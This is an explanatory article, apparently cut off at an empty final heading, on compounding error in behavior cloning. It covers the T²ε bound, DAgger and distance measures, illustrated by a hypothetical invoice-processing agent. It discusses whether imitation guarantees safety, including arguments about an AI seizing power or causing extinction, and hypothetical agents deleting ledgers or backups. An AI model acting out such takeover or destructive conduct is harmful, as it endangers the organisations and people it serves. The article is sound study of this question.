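# Compounding errors in behavior cloning, and what closeness to human behavior can guarantee

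## Learning from demonstrations and judging an agent by its closeness to people

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator is usually a person and sometimes another program. Many authors write "expert" instead, although the method doesn't require the demonstrator to be skilled. Engineers have built self-driving cars, helicopter controllers and game-playing programs this way, and training a language model to predict the next word of human text has the same form. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use robotic grasping as an example of the method's appeal, because showing a robot how to pick something up is simple, while a formula that rewards the right grasp is hard to write.

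Over a long task, a program that matches its demonstrator almost perfectly at each step can still end up in a situation the demonstrator would never have reached, because its small mistakes change what it faces next. This weakness matters for a proposal to accept an AI agent if it behaves much as people do.

### An office agent and its recordings

Suppose a program operates a computer in a company's accounts department to process supplier invoices. For each invoice, it must open the document, find the matching purchase order, compare the two line by line, enter the amounts, ask a manager about anything odd, schedule the payment, and file the record. The job takes 100 steps, and the company has recorded its clerks doing it a few thousand times.

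A situation, which most papers call a "state", is everything that bears on the choice of the next step, including the screen, the open files and what happened earlier in the run. An action is something the agent can do in a situation, such as clicking or messaging the manager. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or a probability for each possible action. The clerks have policies too, even though nobody could write them out. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions when a policy is run, here from the first email to the filed record. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in the trajectory, here 100. Each step has a cost, which is 1 if something is wrong, such as the wrong account being open or a wrong sum having been entered, and 0 otherwise, so a run costs between 0 and 100. The learner sees what the clerks did but never sees these costs.

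Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn from such records. The developer cuts the trajectories into pairs, each holding one situation and the action the clerk took in it, and trains a model to predict the action from the situation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual training loss for a choice among separate actions: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clerk's action, or log loss. A model that gave the clerk's click a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. Training lowers the average over all recorded pairs. A more readable measure of success is the per-step error, ε, which is the average probability that the learner's action differs from the clerk's:

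ε = (1/T) × the sum, over steps 1 to T, of the probability that the two actions differ

The situations in this average come from the clerks' runs, so it barely measures how the model acts in situations the clerks rarely reached. Suppose that at step 12 the deployed agent opens the account of Harlow Ltd when the invoice is from Harlow & Sons. Clerks almost never did this, so hardly any recording contains the screen the agent sees at step 13, which shows one firm's invoice beside another firm's order history. The model still produces an action, since it has probabilities for every situation, but training did almost nothing to make that action sensible. A clerk would notice the mistake and go back, but the recordings contain few examples of this because the clerks seldom had to do it.

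Covariate shift is the gap between the situations in the training data and those the learner's own actions lead to. It causes compounding error, in which total error over the task exceeds what you would expect from the per-step error. If the agent never leaves the Harlow Ltd account, one wrong click loses it 89 of the 100 available units. In the worst case, total error grows with the square of the number of steps. Santana lists several sources for the first mistake, including a model too small to reproduce the demonstrator's choices, too few recordings, noisy inputs and chance in the environment. Demonstrators also hesitate and make mistakes, so a perfect copy would do the same.

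### A network that saw only good driving

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University anticipated the problem in the late 1980s, while building ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes instead of a human driver. The scenes showed the road in many different positions, and each was paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the center of the road. In the paper *ALVINN*, Pomerleau already planned to train on a human driver, but he warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to see how to return to the center after a mistake.

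A version trained on human driving followed within about two years. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the driver's steering from the camera image. Since the driver kept to the middle of the road, the camera never recorded the view from near the edge. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau supplied the missing views with software that shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, as though the van stood up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model calculated the correction for each new image, directing the displaced van toward the point ahead that the driver had been heading for. With these additions, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for stretches of up to half a mile.

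In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau traces the difficulty to a general requirement that the training data represent the full task. ALVINN is evidence that his diagnosis was sound and that his remedy worked. But he reported no run without the shifted images, so there is no measurement of how far the van would have drifted without them.

The remedy also depended on geometry, which let Pomerleau calculate what the road would look like from a meter to the left and what a driver should do there. When a bookkeeping agent opens the wrong account, nobody can calculate the screens, ledger entries and emails that would follow, or how the agent should recover. The shifted images also protected only against the displacements Pomerleau had thought of. On a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network learned to steer largely by the ditch.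 It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, where the ditch was on the left.

### The closeness standard

Behavior cloning trains an agent to resemble people. The closeness standard makes that resemblance a test, accepting an agent if its behavior stays within a stated distance of human behavior. The standard is appealing partly because nobody can write a complete definition of acceptable conduct. For the office agent, that definition would have to cover forged approvals, deleted backups, insulting emails and everything nobody thought to list. But a company can always sample human conduct by recording more clerks.

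In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" agent, which predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it wouldn't carry out an elaborate scheme to seize power unless the user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025) take this argument furthest in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A learner that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and they expect that an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well. The argument depends heavily on that last premise, which can fail through compounding error because an agent can imitate well in every recorded situation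 and badly in situations that its own actions create.

Developers already use a similar standard for language models. After training a model on human text, they often train it further to earn rewards, and subtract a penalty that grows as its behavior moves away from that of a reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all cutting-edge language models of the time were trained this way. Some recent models omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Where developers do apply it, the reference model is itself an imitation of people, so any error in the imitation becomes part of the standard.

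### Measuring the distance

"Within a stated distance" requires a way to measure the distance between two policies that choose actions probabilistically. Three measures recur in the literature. They can be illustrated with one moment in the invoice task, when the sum is above the approval limit and the two possible actions are to ask the manager or to pay without approval.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for the same event. With only two outcomes, it is the difference in how often each policy pays without approval. It also measures how well an observer can tell the policies apart from a single action. If a coin toss decides whether the clerk or the agent acts, and the distance is 0.01, the best possible observer guesses correctly who acted 50.5 percent of the time.

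The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) of the agent relative to the clerk is the logarithm of the agent's probability for an action divided by the clerk's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. Cohen and colleagues explain it as the amount of evidence an observer should expect to gather, when the agent is in fact acting, that it is the agent and not the clerk. It is infinite if the agent sometimes does something the clerk never does, because a single such action proves that the agent is acting. Swapping the agent and the clerk changes the result.

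To calculate the squared Hellinger distance, we take the square root of each probability, subtract the clerk's from the agent's, square the differences and add them up. In the form Foster and colleagues use, it runs from 0 to 2 (some textbooks halve it). It is the same in both directions and never infinite.

The table applies these measures to two pairs of policies. In both, the agent pays without approval one percentage point more often than the clerk.

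| Measure | Clerk 1%, agent 2% | Clerk never, agent 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KL divergence, agent relative to clerk | 0.0039 | infinite |
| KL divergence, clerk relative to agent | 0.0031 | 0.0101 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0017 | 0.0100 |

Total variation distance is the same for an agent that doubles the rate of a rare human lapse and for one that does something no clerk would do. The other measures distinguish the two, and the agent-relative KL divergence is infinite for the second agent. For a language model it is usually very large instead of infinite because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, these models usually give every fragment of text some probability, even if the probability of a whole sequence is extremely small.

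Training on log loss reduces the KL divergence of the clerk relative to the agent. In the right-hand column, this divergence is only 0.0101 even though the agent commits the forbidden act. A developer who wants to exclude acts that no human would commit needs a small divergence in the opposite order, of the agent relative to the clerk, and successful cloning does not by itself guarantee that.

None of these numbers measures quality. Christiano's objection to the copycat uses the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in three seconds 95 percent of the time and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. If it stacks slowly every time, it does something the person never does, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and the agent-relative KL divergence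 is infinite. If it fails every time, the distance falls to 0.95 and the divergence to about 3.0, which makes constant failure the closest imitation available to it by both measures.

### Which situations count

A distance compares probabilities in a set of situations that someone has to choose. Depending on that choice, there are three versions of the closeness standard, and the same agent can score very differently on them.

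The easiest kind of closeness to measure is how closely the agent matches people on each step, in situations that people reached. The developer holds back some of the clerks' runs, shows the agent each situation from them, and compares its action with the clerk's. This measures the per-step error ε again, on fresh recordings. The test needs no further human work, and it carries no risk because the agent's actions never take effect. For the same reason, the agent never reaches the Harlow Ltd screen during the test.

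Measuring how closely an agent matches a clerk at each step, in the situations the agent itself reaches, requires letting the agent act. A clerk reviews each situation and says what they would do there. Foster and colleagues describe the same arrangement as a way of collecting training data, with the demonstrator annotating the learner's trajectory. This takes up clerks' time and exposes the company to whatever the agent does. It can also give a high score to an agent that has made a serious mistake. Once the agent has opened the wrong account, it and the clerk may agree on all the remaining steps, because both are now trying to recover from the same error. The agent then scores 99 out of 100. High agreement shows that the agent acts as a clerk would in the same position, but not whether a clerk would ever have reached that position.

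Closeness over whole trajectories compares how likely each possible sequence of situations and actions is when the agent does the work with how likely it is when a clerk does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, take this as the natural aim, since whoever runs an imitator probably wants events to unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge throughout. They observe that one mistake can lead to completely different events. Their example is a software sales representative who deals with clients by email, where nobody can restart a relationship that has gone wrong.

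The whole-trajectory test is far stricter than a per-step one. Suppose clerks always take the same action in a given situation, and the agent has an independent 1 percent chance of departing from it at each step. The chance that it completes 100 steps without a departure is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the total variation distance between its runs and the clerks' is about 0.63. Many of those departures may be harmless, and neither the per-step error nor the total variation distance distinguishes them from harmful ones. But Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction concerns a whole course of events, and 99 percent per-step agreement with recorded clerks does not establish closeness over a whole course.

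Whole-trajectory closeness is also hard to measure directly. Two clerks will rarely produce identical runs of 100 steps, so counting how often each run occurs doesn't work. KL divergence avoids this problem because, as Cohen and colleagues note, its value for a whole run equals the expected sum of its values at the individual steps. An agent-relative figure of 0.0039 at every step adds up to 0.39 for the run. The expectation is taken over the situations reached by whichever policy comes first in the comparison. For the clerk relative to the agent, those are situations that clerks reach, which the recordings cover. The agent relative to the clerk is the order that penalizes acts no human would commit, but it uses situations the agent reaches, so calculating it requires knowing what a clerk would do on the Harlow Ltd screen.

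## Theory: why errors can grow with the square of task length

A spam filter that misjudges one email in 1,000 makes about ten mistakes in 10,000 emails. How it classifies one email doesn't affect which email arrives next, so its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of emails. Supervised learning theory usually assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same source as its training data, whatever the model predicts. But an agent that acts on its predictions changes its own inputs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on how much this can worsen the agent's performance.

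Let J be the expected total cost of a run. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation, and that the learner's per-step error, averaged over the situations the demonstrator reaches, is ε. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

If mistakes only added up, as they do for the spam filter, the extra cost would be about Tε. Compounding accounts for the additional factor of T. The theorem holds for every cost function within these limits, so the company in the invoice example doesn't need to write down which steps it would count as bad. But the bound must therefore also cover the harshest cost function, which assigns the full cost of 1 to every step after a departure from the demonstrator's path.

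### From per-step error to total cost

The proof has two parts. Suppose a clerk processes an invoice in T steps while the agent watches. At each step the agent names the action it would take, but only the clerk's action takes effect. The agent's answer at step t is wrong with probability ε_t, and these probabilities average ε over the T steps. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most their sum, Tε. Now suppose the agent processes the same invoice alone. As long as its answers would have been right, it takes the same actions, sees the same screens and incurs the same costs as the clerk. So the chance that its run ever departs from the clerk's is also at most Tε.

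A departure adds at most T to the total loss, because there are only T steps and the loss at each step is at most 1. Multiplying this by the chance of a departure, which is at most Tε, gives a bound of T²ε. The bound allows for the maximum loss at every step after a departure because the argument uses no information about what the agent does from then on.

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) restates the proof one step at a time, which shows why the timing of mistakes matters. A mistake at step t can spoil only that step and the ones after it, T − t + 1 in all. Suppose that in a 100-step task, one agent opens the wrong document at step 1 in 10 percent of runs, another misfiles the record at step 100 in 10 percent of runs, and both otherwise match the clerks. Both have the same average per-step error, 0.001, but in the worst case the early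 mistake adds 10 units of cost on average, which is the full T²ε, and the late one adds 0.1.

### A mistake that the agent never repairs

Suppose instead that the agent has the same chance of erring at every step, and is completely lost after its first mistake. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this case to explain the quadratic growth. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because the agent has to get the previous t − 1 steps right, and it then loses the T − t + 1 steps that remain. Summing over all possible times of the first mistake gives

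expected extra cost = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε

With ε = 0.001, the agent matches the clerks on 99.9 percent of steps, and the formula gives these values:

| Steps (T) | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected extra cost | Bound, T²ε | Most a run can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,001 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

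At 100 steps the expected cost is about half the bound, because a mistake that is equally likely at any step comes, on average, about halfway through. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the cost by nearly 90, close to the factor of 100 that a square law would give. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by only about 24, because almost every run of 10,000 steps goes wrong early and the cost is already near its maximum. At 1,000 steps the bound equals the most that any run can cost, so it is no longer informative, although the agent in this example still loses more than a third of the task. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore write the limit as the smaller of T and εT², up to a constant factor.

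Under this bound, a developer who wants to guarantee at most one unit of extra cost needs ε to be no more than 1/T². That is one disagreement in 10,000 steps for a 100-step task and one in a million for a 1,000-step task. If a test finds no disagreement in n independent steps, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that ε is below about 3/n. Verifying the 1,000-step guarantee would therefore take about three million recorded steps with no disagreement, while a few thousand recorded invoices of 100 steps each contain only a few hundred thousand steps.

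### Problems that reach the limit

A better proof can't lower the bound without further assumptions, because there are problems in which the cost really does grow this fast. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite two. In a three-state problem that Ross and Bagnell constructed, the learner's cost is

J(learner) = (1 − εT) × J(demonstrator) + T²ε

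The learner incurs the maximum cost, T, with probability εT, and otherwise incurs the same cost as the demonstrator. The arithmetic is the same as for the agent that opens the wrong document at step 1.

*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) borrows a small problem called LOOP from that line of work, in which the learner can enter a situation that no demonstration contains and keep making errors until the end. It also presents CLIFF, a problem in which one mistake puts the learner in an absorbing state, which no later action can leave. The learner can fail for the rest of the task in both problems. In LOOP this happens because it lacks an example of what to do, which a demonstrator could supply, whereas no example would help in CLIFF once the mistake has happened.

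The other example that Ross and colleagues cite comes from Kääriäinen (2006) and concerns predicting a sequence. During training, the learner predicts each output from the correct previous output. In use, it has only its own previous output to go on. If its error rate in training is ε, the expected number of wrong outputs in a sequence of length T can reach

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

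This formula can be derived from the example of a learner imitating a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. After a wrong output, the learner keeps alternating, so every output is wrong until another mistake corrects the pattern. For ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100 and about 284 in a sequence of 1,000. These figures are slightly lower than those for the agent that never recovers, because a second mistake can cancel the first. In a very long sequence, about half the outputs are wrong.

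In the alternating sequence, the learner never reaches an unfamiliar state. It has seen many examples of what follows a 0 or a 1, and it applies the rule correctly 99.9 percent of the time. Its outputs are wrong because an early slip carries forward to the outputs after it. More practice on the rule would make slips rarer, but the learner can correct one only if it knows its position in the sequence.

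Ross and Bagnell's three-state problem shows that a learner with per-step error ε can lose T²ε, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning wouldn't produce that learner. Given a single recorded run, behavior cloning would copy the demonstrator perfectly and lose nothing. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) likewise describes Ross and Bagnell's 2010 result as a statement about the worst ratio of lost value to per-step error.

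Rajaraman and colleagues prove that any learning method given N recorded runs has an expected loss of at least the order of ST²/N on some task with S possible situations and T steps. The recordings will miss some situations, so they give the learner no information about what the demonstrator would do there or where its own actions would lead. The proof uses a task in which wrong guesses in those situations cause the largest possible loss. Behavior cloning matches this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, so no method that relies on recordings alone can improve on its growth with T across all such tasks. In these worst cases, a task twice as long needs four times as many recordings to keep the loss the same.

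### Demonstrators who act at random

The theorem assumed that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, but clerks don't. Suppose they query an odd invoice by email half the time and by phone the other half, and either is fine. An agent that always emails will disagree with them on half of those steps no matter how much it trains, without doing the company any harm.

*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) extends the analysis to such demonstrators. The result applies to a learner that always takes the same action in a given situation at a given step, and whose chance of disagreeing with the demonstrator is at most ε at every step. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most 2√ε × T². The square root makes this bound far weaker than T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100,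 the bound is 632, but the largest possible shortfall is 100. Lowering the bound to 10 would require an ε of about one in four million, compared with one in 1,000 under the theorem for deterministic demonstrators.

The square root arises because we don't know where the disagreements lie. For a small number δ, a situation is settled if the demonstrator takes the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − δ. In settled situations, the two differ with probability at most δ. Unsettled situations make up at most a share ε/δ of those the demonstrator reaches, since otherwise the overall disagreement would exceed ε. The per-step discrepancy is therefore at most δ + ε/δ. Setting δ = √ε minimizes this bound, giving 2√ε.

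Syed and Schapire also prove a bound for demonstrators who are close to optimal. The shortfall is then at most 4εT³ plus the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. Halving ε halves the first term, whereas halving the general bound requires cutting ε to a quarter. Intuitively, if a near-optimal demonstrator varies between two actions, both must be good, so it hardly matters which one the learner copies. But the near-optimal bound has an extra factor of T, so at 100 steps it is tighter than the general bound only when ε is below about one in 40,000, even for a perfect demonstrator.

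A learner that also chooses at random can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues show that if the total variation distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's action probabilities averages ε, the loss is again at most of the order of T²ε. The original argument still applies because the two random choices can be paired so that they differ only with probability ε. But a small ε takes more data to reach, because learning how often a clerk phones takes many more recordings than learning that a clerk always phones.

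The same result holds for tasks with no fixed end, where researchers usually apply a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, so that a reward k steps in the future counts for γ^k of its value. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then replaces the horizon, and γ = 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps. Xu, Li and Yu (2019) prove in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* that, when rewards are no larger than 1 in size, the difference in value is at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the learner's situations drifting away from the demonstrator's, and the other from adding up the rewards lost in those situations.

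*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example that shows how little disagreement this requires. A single choice at the start leads permanently to one of two situations. The demonstrator picks the better one 90 percent of the time, and the learner picks it 85 percent of the time. If the better situation gives a reward of 1 per step and the worse one gives −1, then at γ = 0.99 the learner falls short of the demonstrator by 9.9, against a bound of 10. The average distance between the two policies is only 0.0005, because they differ by 0.05 on the first step alone, which carries 1 percent of the weight. The learner does nothing a person wouldn't do, since the demonstrator also ends up in the worse situation sometimes, but the learner ends up there 15 percent of the time instead of 10.

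### When a mistake costs less than the rest of the task

T²ε is an upper limit, and a learner reaches it only on tasks where mistakes do lasting damage. Suppose the office agent notices each mistake and undoes it within three steps. Over 1,000 steps at ε = 0.001, it makes about one mistake, so its expected extra cost is about 3 units, compared with 368 for the agent that never recovers. Many departures from the clerk's behavior add no cost, such as opening the purchase order before the invoice, and some might even be improvements.

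The relevant length can also be shorter than the whole job, because it counts only the steps over which an error can carry forward. Ten invoices of 100 steps each make 1,000 steps, but if the agent starts each invoice afresh, an error in one can't affect the next, and the expected loss is ten times 4.9, or 49 units. It rises toward 368 only if mistakes carry over, as when the agent saves a wrong bank account in a supplier's record and keeps using it. An agent that keeps its own notes and files over weeks has many more ways to carry a mistake forward than one that starts each task from a clean copy.

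The quadratic growth also depends on counting cost at every step. If the total cost of a run of any length is at most R, a departure adds at most R to it. The chance of departing is still at most Tε, so the bound becomes RTε, which grows in proportion to T.

The most important case is a single bad event, such as the agent deleting the company's ledger. The cost is 1 if it happens during the run and 0 if it doesn't, so R is 1, and

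P(event when the learner acts) ≤ P(event when the demonstrator acts) + Tε

Irpan and colleagues prove a bound that grows linearly with T for tasks that either succeed or fail at the end, such as a robot grasping an object. They call an action catastrophic if even the best possible policy couldn't succeed after it. Let ε be the average chance that the learner takes a catastrophic action, given that it hasn't already taken one, and let c be the greatest chance that an action that isn't catastrophic still leads, by bad luck, to a state where success is impossible. The probability of failure is then at most T(ε + c). They attribute the difference from Ross and Bagnell's T²ε to how often the learner is penalized for a mistake, which is once at the end in their tasks and at every remaining step in Ross and Bagnell's.

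Of the two agents that make a mistake in 10 percent of runs, the one that errs at the beginning of the invoice had a worst-case accumulated error of 10, and the one that errs at the end had 0.1. But if the mistake itself is the disaster, the timing doesn't matter, and each agent causes the disaster in 10 percent of runs.

Linear growth is much slower, but the guarantee is still weak. Suppose clerks delete the ledger in one in a million runs. For an agent with ε = 0.001 on a 100-step task, the bound allows a deletion rate of just over 10 percent, about 100,000 times the human rate. An agent that differed from the clerks only by deleting the ledger would come close to that rate while still agreeing with them on 99.9 percent of steps.

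## Theory: asking the demonstrator to correct the learner's own mistakes

The clerks' recordings rarely show the Harlow Ltd screen, but any clerk who saw it would know what to do next. Interactive imitation learning collects these missing answers by having the learner do the task, then asking the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations the learner reached.

Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods of this kind alongside their T²ε theorem. One of them, forward training, uses a separate policy for every step. The developer trains a policy for step 1 on what clerks do first, lets the agent take that step, and asks clerks what they would do next. The developer then trains the policy for step 2 on their answers, and so on to the end of the task. By step 13, the agent has taken 12 steps by itself and has sometimes opened the wrong account, so the training data for that step include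 the Harlow Ltd screen. But a 100-step task requires 100 policies, and Ross and colleagues point out that the developer can't stop before training the last one.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) gradually transfers control from the demonstrator to learned policies. At first the demonstrator chooses every action. In each round, the developer trains a new policy on the demonstrator's answers in the situations that the current mixture reaches, and gives it a small fraction α of the demonstrator's remaining control. After n rounds the demonstrator keeps a share of (1 − α)^n. For a task of T steps, the guarantee requires α on the order of 1/T² and about T² log T rounds, or roughly 46,000 rounds for 100 steps if we ignore constant factors. At each step, the finished agent picks at random among all the policies from training, including the poor ones.

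### DAgger on the office agent

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, produces a single policy and needs far fewer rounds in theory. Ross and colleagues' procedure is as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recorded runs.
2. Let this policy do the task for a batch of runs.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in every situation the policy reached.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
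5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in tests.

Suppose the company has 3,000 recorded invoices of 100 steps each, or 300,000 situation-action pairs. In the first round, the agent trained on them processes 200 invoices. In two of these runs, it opens the wrong account, Harlow Ltd, at step 12 and stays there until the end. A clerk then labels all 20,000 situations with the action the agent should have taken. In the two bad runs, the clerk marks the correct account at step 12, and for the remaining 88 steps nearly always answers that the agent should close the Harlow account and search again. The agent was in control throughout, so these labels don't change what happened, but they give the next policy 176 examples of being in the wrong account, a situation the recordings barely contained.

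In the second round, the retrained agent still occasionally opens the wrong account, but now it closes it. Closing it returns the agent to a search page with "Harlow" still in the search box and Harlow Ltd at the top of the results. Clerks usually arrive at this page with an empty box, so the agent has few examples to learn from, and it clicks the top result again. It goes back and forth between the two pages until the run ends. When asked what to do on the search page, the clerk says to type the supplier's full name. The third policy trains on 340,000 pairs, which cover both the wrong account and the search page that follows it.

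The second round was necessary because correcting one mistake led the agent into a new situation. Keeping the old data matters because a policy trained only on the latest batch could lose the ability to handle an ordinary invoice. DAgger outperformed behavior cloning in Ross and colleagues' tests on two video games. Developers now train some language models with a similar method called on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades the learner's own text.

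### Replacing the demonstrator one step at a time

The guarantee for DAgger depends on how much damage a single mistake can do. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the task. A task is recoverable if u is small compared with T. Now let ε be the average probability that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that

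J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε

To see why, imagine 101 ways of splitting the 100 steps of processing an invoice between the agent and a clerk. In version 0 the clerk does everything. In version 1 the agent takes the first step and the clerk does the rest, and so on up to version 100, where the agent does everything.

The agent takes the first 11 steps in both version 11 and version 12, so both reach the same situations with the same probabilities. At step 12, the clerk acts in version 11 and the agent acts in version 12, and the clerk finishes the job in both. If the agent picks the action the clerk would have picked, the expected costs are equal. If it picks another, the expected cost rises by at most u. So the expected cost of version 12 is at most u × ε₁₂ more than that of version 11, where ε₁₂ is the probability that the agent disagrees with the clerk at step 12 of its own runs.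 The same argument applies to every neighboring pair of versions. Adding up the 100 bounds gives u × (ε₁ + ... + ε₁₀₀), which is uTε.

No clerk takes over when the company deploys the agent, and the proof doesn't assume one does. If the agent fails to recover from a mistake, it disagrees with the clerk again at the next step, which also counts toward ε. An agent stuck in the Harlow Ltd account for 88 steps therefore has a high ε, whereas the ε in the T²ε theorem didn't include those steps.

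### Why one of the policies must do well

The uTε theorem needs a policy with a small ε in the situations it reaches, but every retraining changes those situations. The second office agent fitted all the data available then and still failed on a search page that none of the data covered. Ross and colleagues deal with this by treating DAgger as online learning, in which a learner commits to a policy in each round and only then finds out its loss. The rule for calculating the loss can change from round to round, even in a way designed to hurt the learner.

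A learner's average regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight and used in every round. Suppose a learner's policies had losses of 4, 2, 1 and 1 percent in four rounds, an average of 2 percent. If the best single policy would have averaged 0.5 percent, the learner's average regret is 1.5 percentage points. A method is no-regret if its average regret falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows.

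In DAgger, a policy's loss in each round is its disagreement with the demonstrator in the situations that round's policy reached. Retraining on all the data so far therefore chooses the policy with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far. This strategy, called follow-the-leader, is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl without a flat bottom, so one more batch of data can shift the best policy only slightly.

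The guarantee then follows quickly. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy on all the data from N rounds, and γ_N the average regret. The average loss of DAgger's policies, each in its own situations, is at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one policy is no worse than the average. For that policy, the uTε theorem limits the extra cost to uT(ε_N + γ_N). Since γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N, about uT rounds are enough to reduce uTγ_N to a constant, ignoring logarithmic factors. So

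J(best policy in the sequence) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε_N + a constant

This policy may not be the last one, so the procedure ends with tests. A developer who instead picks one policy from the sequence at random and uses it for the whole task gets the same guarantee on average.

This version of the theorem assumes unlimited runs in every round. With limited data, chance variation between runs adds another term. For u = 2 and T = 100, Ross and colleagues' formula requires about 240,000 runs, with the demonstrator answering at every step, to keep that term's contribution to the total cost below one unit with 95 percent confidence. They suggest that a sharper analysis could make the requirement grow roughly with T instead of T². The convexity assumption also fails for modern agents, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. For these agents, the theorem explains why DAgger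 might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### A typing slip and a deleted backup

Suppose the agent types 1,250 as 1,520. That step adds 1 unit of loss because a wrong sum is now in the field. A clerk who takes over selects the field, which adds another unit because the wrong sum is still there, and then retypes the amount. The slip adds 2 units in total, no matter when it happens. If every possible mistake adds 2 units, u is 2, and an agent with an error rate of ε = 0.001 in the situations it reaches itself loses at most 0.2 units over 100 steps and 2 units over 1,000. The T²ε bound, with the same ε measured in the demonstrator's situations, allows losses of 10 and 1,000 units.

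Now suppose the agent deletes the only backup of the company's ledger, and each step without a backup adds a penalty of 1. A clerk who takes over can't restore the backup. A deletion at step 12 of 100 adds a total penalty of 89, and one at step 1 adds 100, so u equals T and uTε is T²ε again. More answers from clerks can help only by making the deletion rarer.

The quadratic growth in this bound can actually occur when mistakes are permanent. *Of Moments and Matching* shows this with the CLIFF problem, where u is of the order of T. An error rate of κ in a single situation can then produce a performance gap of the order of κT², even if the demonstrator shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. In LOOP, where the demonstrator always knows how to recover, u is 1.

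Because u is a maximum, one irreversible action is enough to make it large for the whole task. The step-by-step argument allows a finer calculation that uses a separate cost for each kind of mistake. Suppose an agent working for 1,000 steps makes a typing slip once in 1,000 steps and deletes the backup once in 100,000. The slips add about 2 units of cost per run. The deletions add about 5, although they are 100 times rarer and barely change the average agreement rate.

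Many mistakes fall between these cases because their effects fade. If a fifth of the remaining effect disappears at each step after the demonstrator takes over, u is about 5, however long the task. For actions that vary by degree, such as steering, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a graded definition, in which the added cost is at most a constant μ times the size of the departure, so a small steering error counts for less than a large one.

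Whether a task is recoverable also depends on how the agent carries it out. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies DAgger's guarantee to a model that writes a program over several attempts, and assumes one-step recoverability. This assumption is reasonable when the model can replace a bad draft with a good one, but an agent that runs its drafts on a live system could delete files that no later draft can restore.

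Developers would ideally measure recoverability instead of assuming it. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to look a few steps ahead and predict whether a simulated robot that has strayed from the demonstrator's states can return to them. These predictions correlated strongly with how often the robot returned. But they are about whether the learner can return on its own, whereas u is defined for the case where the demonstrator takes over.

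For a single bad event, such as the loss of the ledger, u is at most 1, so the bound is Tε. This bound grows at least as fast with T as the one for behavior cloning. The two differ in where the developer measures ε.

### What DAgger demands

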